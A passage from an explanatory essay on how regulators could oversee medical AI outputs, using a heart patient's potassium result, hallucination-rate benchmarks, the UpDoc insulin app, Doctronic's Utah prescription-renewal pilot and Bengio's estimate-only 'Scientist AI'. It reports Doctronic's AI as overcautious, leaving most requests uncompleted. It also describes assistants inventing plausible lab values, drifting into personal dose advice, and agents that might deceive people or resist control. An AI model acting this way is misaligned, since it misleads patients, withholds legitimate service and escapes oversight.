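If her potassium is rising quickly, she may need a test today, so the booking may not be as harmless as it looks. An official applying graded oversight to this reply would have to decide whether the booking counts as a minor errand or as a medical judgement about urgency.

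The potassium reading can go wrong in two ways. The assistant might copy the wrong figure, perhaps from a column of older results, or it might copy the right figure from a spoiled sample. If blood cells burst after a nurse draws the blood, they leak potassium and raise the result. Laboratories usually print a warning when this happens, but if the assistant overlooks it, the 5.6 will be copied correctly and still not match the patient's actual potassium level. The later sentences are based on that number, so she may halve a drug that she needs.

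She can check whether the assistant copied the measurement correctly by looking at her printout. The predicted 4% would be much harder to check, because she doesn't know where it came from. A doctor who receives a wrong potassium result from a laboratory is also dealing with a measurement, but usually has nothing to compare it with.

### No declared purpose

Device law and much of the AI Act depend on what a maker intends its product for. The maker of a general assistant can decline to name a medical purpose even though millions of people ask the assistant medical questions.

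*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) argues that tools regulators developed for predictive AI do not work for general assistants. A developer trains a predictive model, such as one that scores sepsis risk, for one task, using cases with known answers. Evaluators can hold back some of those cases and count how often the model gets them right. They know what to test and which inputs to expect, and a second team can repeat the work.

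Developers first train a generative model to fill in missing words, and it can then do many tasks it wasn't trained for. Evaluators therefore test general abilities, often with multiple-choice questions, but those abilities are often only weakly linked to real tasks. The model may also behave differently after another company adapts it or when a user rephrases a question. Wang and Barocas conclude that rules for generative models as a class tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the models' uses have little in common.

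An experiment with the public supports their point about testing. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions. But a regulator who had tested only the models would have badly overestimated how much they helped people.

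Wang and Barocas recommend regulating applications and their consequences instead of the underlying technology. That works when somebody has chosen the application in advance, as a hospital does when it buys a model to summarise discharge letters, but it works less well for the blood test, where the patient creates the application by typing her question. The most promising answer is probably to look at what the maker has built around the model. The FDA inferred a medical use from the design and marketing of WHOOP's blood pressure feature, and it could reason similarly about an assistant that invites people to upload laboratory results.

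### Conversations that drift towards direction

The patient might first ask what spironolactone does, then whether 5.6 is high, then whether it is dangerous for someone with her heart condition, and only then what the assistant would do in her place. Each reply would be only a little more directive than the one before. Once she has mentioned her 50 mg dose, an assistant that says "people at this level usually halve it" is telling her to take 25 mg. A reviewer who saw only that sentence would probably classify it as general information.

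The FDA's idea of directiveness as a continuum fits this well, but reviewers would have to read whole conversations to apply it. Tests made of single questions will miss some of the drift. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of turning into personal medical advice, independently of the others. The chance that a conversation of ten replies contains some is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

and for 20 replies it is 64%. Real replies are not independent, and a worried patient who keeps asking may push the chance higher.

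Performance can also change over a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code across several messages. The models they tested did 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions at once. The result may differ for medical advice, but patients do tend to reveal things gradually. The heart patient might mention only in her sixth message that she also takes potassium tablets.

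A maker could stop the drift by having the assistant refuse the last question. This would protect a patient who was about to halve the dose of a drug she needed, but it could leave someone with a potassium level of 6.9 unaware that they should go to hospital at once.

### Readings that may be invented

If part of the photograph is blurred, an assistant that cannot read the sodium result might still report 139, an ordinary value that the patient would have no reason to question. The sentence would look like a measurement, with a number and a unit, but the figure would not have come from a procedure with a known error.

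The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, even though *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks that model second for the share of questions answered correctly. On an earlier version of the test, whose figures are not comparable with these, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

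These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not as a share of all the answers it gave. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and give no partial answers. The model with a rate of 59% would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, so 24 of its 84 answers, or 29%, would be wrong. The model with a rate of 11% would give about four wrong answers out of 64, or 6%. The test shows that leading models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer when they don't know, but it covers recall of difficult facts, so it can't show how often an assistant misreads a laboratory report.

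Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of the guessing on how developers score models. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

L / (1 + L),

which has the same form as the treatment threshold. Artificial Analysis' net score counts a wrong answer as heavily as a right one, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. For a potassium reading that will change someone's dose, L might be 19, and the assistant should leave the space blank unless it is 95% sure.

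An assistant could follow such a rule only if it could tell how sure to be. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models nearly 2,000 medical exam questions and had them state their confidence. No model was more than about 5 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and the weaker models tended to be more confident than the stronger ones. These models are two years old, though, and the newer guessing rates suggest that some makers' models have improved since.

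Users also misjudge how reliable a model's answers are. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. The five fluent sentences after the potassium figure in the blood-test reply may therefore make the figure seem more reliable than it is.

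There is less independent evidence about doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes research by Doximity, whose own dose-checking tool outperformed the general models in its tests. Doximity sells to doctors who might otherwise use those models, so its findings need an independent check.

### How makers and the AI Act govern assistants

AI developers' usage policies come closest to treating outputs differently by kind. OpenAI's October 2025 policies barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic's September 2025 policy covered businesses that use its models to build consumer products for healthcare decisions. If the product gave advice or recommendations, a qualified professional had to review them first, and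 users had to be told about the AI.

Such rules put much of the duty on the user. A patient who asks whether to halve her spironolactone is seeking tailored advice without involving a professional, so on a strict reading she breaks the rule by asking. OpenAI said at the time that the model's behaviour had not changed.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps, and described it as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic announced similar connections to health records for Claude the same month. Connecting records should reduce copying errors, since the assistant receives the potassium result as data instead of reading it from a blurred photograph. It also makes replies more personal, and a general remark about potassium becomes more directive when the assistant has access to the patient's prescriptions.

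The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate it, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

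These duties depend on the model and, for the strictest, on how much computing went into it, regardless of whether its replies are measurements, inferences or recommendations. Wang and Barocas think such technical proxies are a poor guide to most harms. A computing threshold can exclude a model that spreads misinformation but needed little computing, and include a harmless one that needed a lot. They would accept technical rules only where rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may qualify. The case of the heart patient's dose doesn't, so she depends on device law, consumer law and the maker's own choices.

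### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed calculation

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how a company can put a conversational model into a narrow medical product. The FDA's clearance letter is dated 23 December 2025 (FDA, 2025), and the company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, according to McGuireWoods. Salazar instead puts the clearance in the same week of June 2026 as the dispute over Doctronic.

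The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the product works:

1. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. She also sets instructions for high and low readings.
2. The patient reports her readings, meals and symptoms by voice, text or a connected meter.
3. Software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings.
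4. The app gives the patient her instructions.

According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation and a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Under the working definitions, the app makes recommendations, and a wrong dose of insulin can kill. Yet the FDA required no clinical study to clear it. The agency relied on software testing, on studies in which patients and clinicians used the app, and on the app's similarity to an older device. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics says it thinks the FDA let UpDoc take the ordinary route, rather than treating it as a new kind of device, because its use is narrow and well controlled. The firm also traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant for insulin.

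The fixed algorithm prevents an invented dose, but the patient can still get the wrong dose if the app mishears a reading. Suppose her clinician's rule adds two units of insulin if the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL. The patient reports 124, 126 and 115, which average 122, so her dose should stay the same. If the app records "one fifteen" as 150, the average becomes 133, and the algorithm applies the rule correctly but adds two units she shouldn't get. The language model has then caused harm by getting a measurement wrong, although it never recommended anything.

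The company could reduce this risk by having the app repeat each number back, or by taking readings straight from the meter. The FDA's summary gives no error rate for spoken readings. It allows UpDoc to make some future changes without a new application, as long as any data from a new source exactly matches manually entered values and the dosing logic stays deterministic.

### Doctronic: is a renewal a clinical decision?

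Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions in Utah, but it can't change a dose or renew controlled drugs. The state temporarily waived some of its rules for the company, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A patient picks from about 190 medicines, answers questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system confirms the prescription in a national pharmacy database.

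The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in a letter of 20 April it recommended suspending it immediately. The state had described renewals as routine and guideline-based, but the board argued that each one requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", in which a doctor should look for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. Otherwise a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

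The state and the board disagree about how to classify one output, "renew for 90 days". The state treats it mostly as paperwork that follows an earlier medical decision, while the board considers it a new decision to continue treatment. The wording fits both readings, which further weakens the premise that people can classify outputs by looking at them. The board is right that continuing a drug can be a mistake, but that doesn't mean the doctors who now approve refills reassess every patient. A hurried doctor may ask fewer questions than the software does.

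The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stresses that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In a second phase, physicians would review renewals soon after the system issued them, and in a third they would check only a random sample. The state also said medical professionals had vetted the plan. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the programme's own oversight board consists of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

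Doctronic moves to the next phase separately for each group of medicines. Nonalgorithmic gives the phases as 250 requests reviewed beforehand, then 1,000 reviewed afterwards. If reviewers found no serious errors in the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none in all 1,250, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. That may be low enough for a drug that seldom causes trouble, but 24 serious errors in 10,000 renewals would be a lot for one that can cause fatal bleeding.

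Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, and warns that agreement measures compliance with a protocol, not safety. Agreement also needs a baseline, because if physicians would have renewed 95% of the same prescriptions anyway, a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 95% of the time. Slides from the State of Utah provide a better comparison, showing that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. The slides also describe the system as generally overcautious.

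That caution means the AI leaves most requests uncompleted. From January to September it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317, according to Nonalgorithmic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that in October the state added outside evaluators and new pilots in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

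Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In an Associated Press interview carried by ABC News, they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

Output type explains little of the difference between the two products. UpDoc changes a dangerous drug, while Doctronic continues drugs that a clinician has already chosen. UpDoc is still easier to accept, because the patient's own clinician writes the rule and can follow the results. A Doctronic renewal may bypass the doctor who knows why the patient started the drug.

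### Labelling each claim

One possible remedy is for general assistants to label every sentence as a measurement, an inference, a prediction or a recommendation. The blood-test reply suggests that the labels would often be arguable. They could also do harm, because an invented sodium level would be more convincing if it were labelled a measurement.

Labels showing where each claim came from would be more useful. The assistant could mark the potassium figure as copied from the patient's report and show the line in the photograph, so that she would notice any warning printed beside it that the assistant had missed. It could mark the 4% as an estimate with no source. Developers can partly automate the checking of these labels by testing whether 5.6 appears in the photograph. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's confidence.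 But a busy patient may ignore small grey labels.

### Stricter checks only when the assistant acts

A regulator could check only the actions an assistant takes, not what it says in conversation. Actions are easier to find than advice. A booking or a prescription leaves a record, and the assistant's maker can require the user's approval before each one. This approach makes good sense for payments, deleted files and messages sent in someone's name.

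In the blood-test conversation, the rule would put the check in the wrong place. The assistant's only action is to book a test, which the patient can cancel with a phone call. The dangerous step is halving the dose, and she does that herself. The rule would also give uncertain results for UpDoc. Salazar counts UpDoc as autonomous action because no clinician approves each dose, but the patient still has to inject the insulin. If a regulator decided that UpDoc only gives instructions, it would face lighter checks than an app for booking appointments.

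### Systems that only estimate

A more ambitious remedy is to build AI that estimates and never pursues a goal. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and Bengio has since founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. Their main worry is that highly capable agents might deceive people or resist control, which is a much larger danger than a wrong dose. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

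P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose there are two explanations for the patient's 5.6, a 70% chance that the drug raised her potassium and a 30% chance that the sample was spoiled. If it was the drug, a repeat test has an 80% chance of being high again. If it was the sample, the chance is 5%. The system would answer

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 58%.

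An assistant that settled on the drug as the cause would give 80% and be overconfident. Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guardrail for other AI. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was above a limit. People would still have to choose the limit, which involves the same value judgements as setting any treatment threshold.

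Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its reasons and the alternatives, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky thought that people worried about dangerous AI had neglected the safer option of building tools. His tool would still make recommendations, so he drew the line between recommendation and action, whereas Bengio and colleagues draw it earlier, at estimation.

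Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky's idea in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will outcompete tools because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and expensive, and because a system learns and infers better if it can choose what to do next, such as which data to collect or which calculation to run. The heart patient's assistant, for example, would give a better estimate if it could check whether the laboratory had flagged her sample.

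Doctronic illustrates the first reason. When physicians were approving every renewal, one of its executives told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work". Its co-founder hopes that doctors will manage thousands more patients than they can now, which they couldn't do while approving every request. Gwern's argument is about incentives, though, which regulators can change. A company that insists on approval is at less of a disadvantage if every competitor has to do the same.

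A harder objection is that people or other programs can turn estimates into actions. Suppose someone asks an estimate-only system for the chance that the patient will be well in a month at each of three doses, and it answers 55% for 50 mg, 70% for 25 mg and 60% for none. A few lines of code can pick the highest and send the prescription:

chosen dose = the dose with the largest P(well in a month | dose).

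The combination is an agent, even though most of it only produces estimates. Estimates can also change what they describe without such a program, for example when doctors withhold treatment because a patient's forecast is poor.

Separating the parts still has some value. The few lines of code contain the goal, so a regulator can read them, ask who chose "well in a month", and hold that person responsible. The division resembles the one between SCHUFA and the banks and has the same weakness, because the company that makes the estimates may not know who has attached code to them or what that code does.

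For the patient at home, the improvement might be greatest in the sentence that states her potassium level, which graded oversight would check least. If the photograph of her printout were blurred, a system built to report its uncertainty could give an 80% chance that the level is 5.6 and a 20% chance that it is 3.6. She would then look at the printout before changing her dose.
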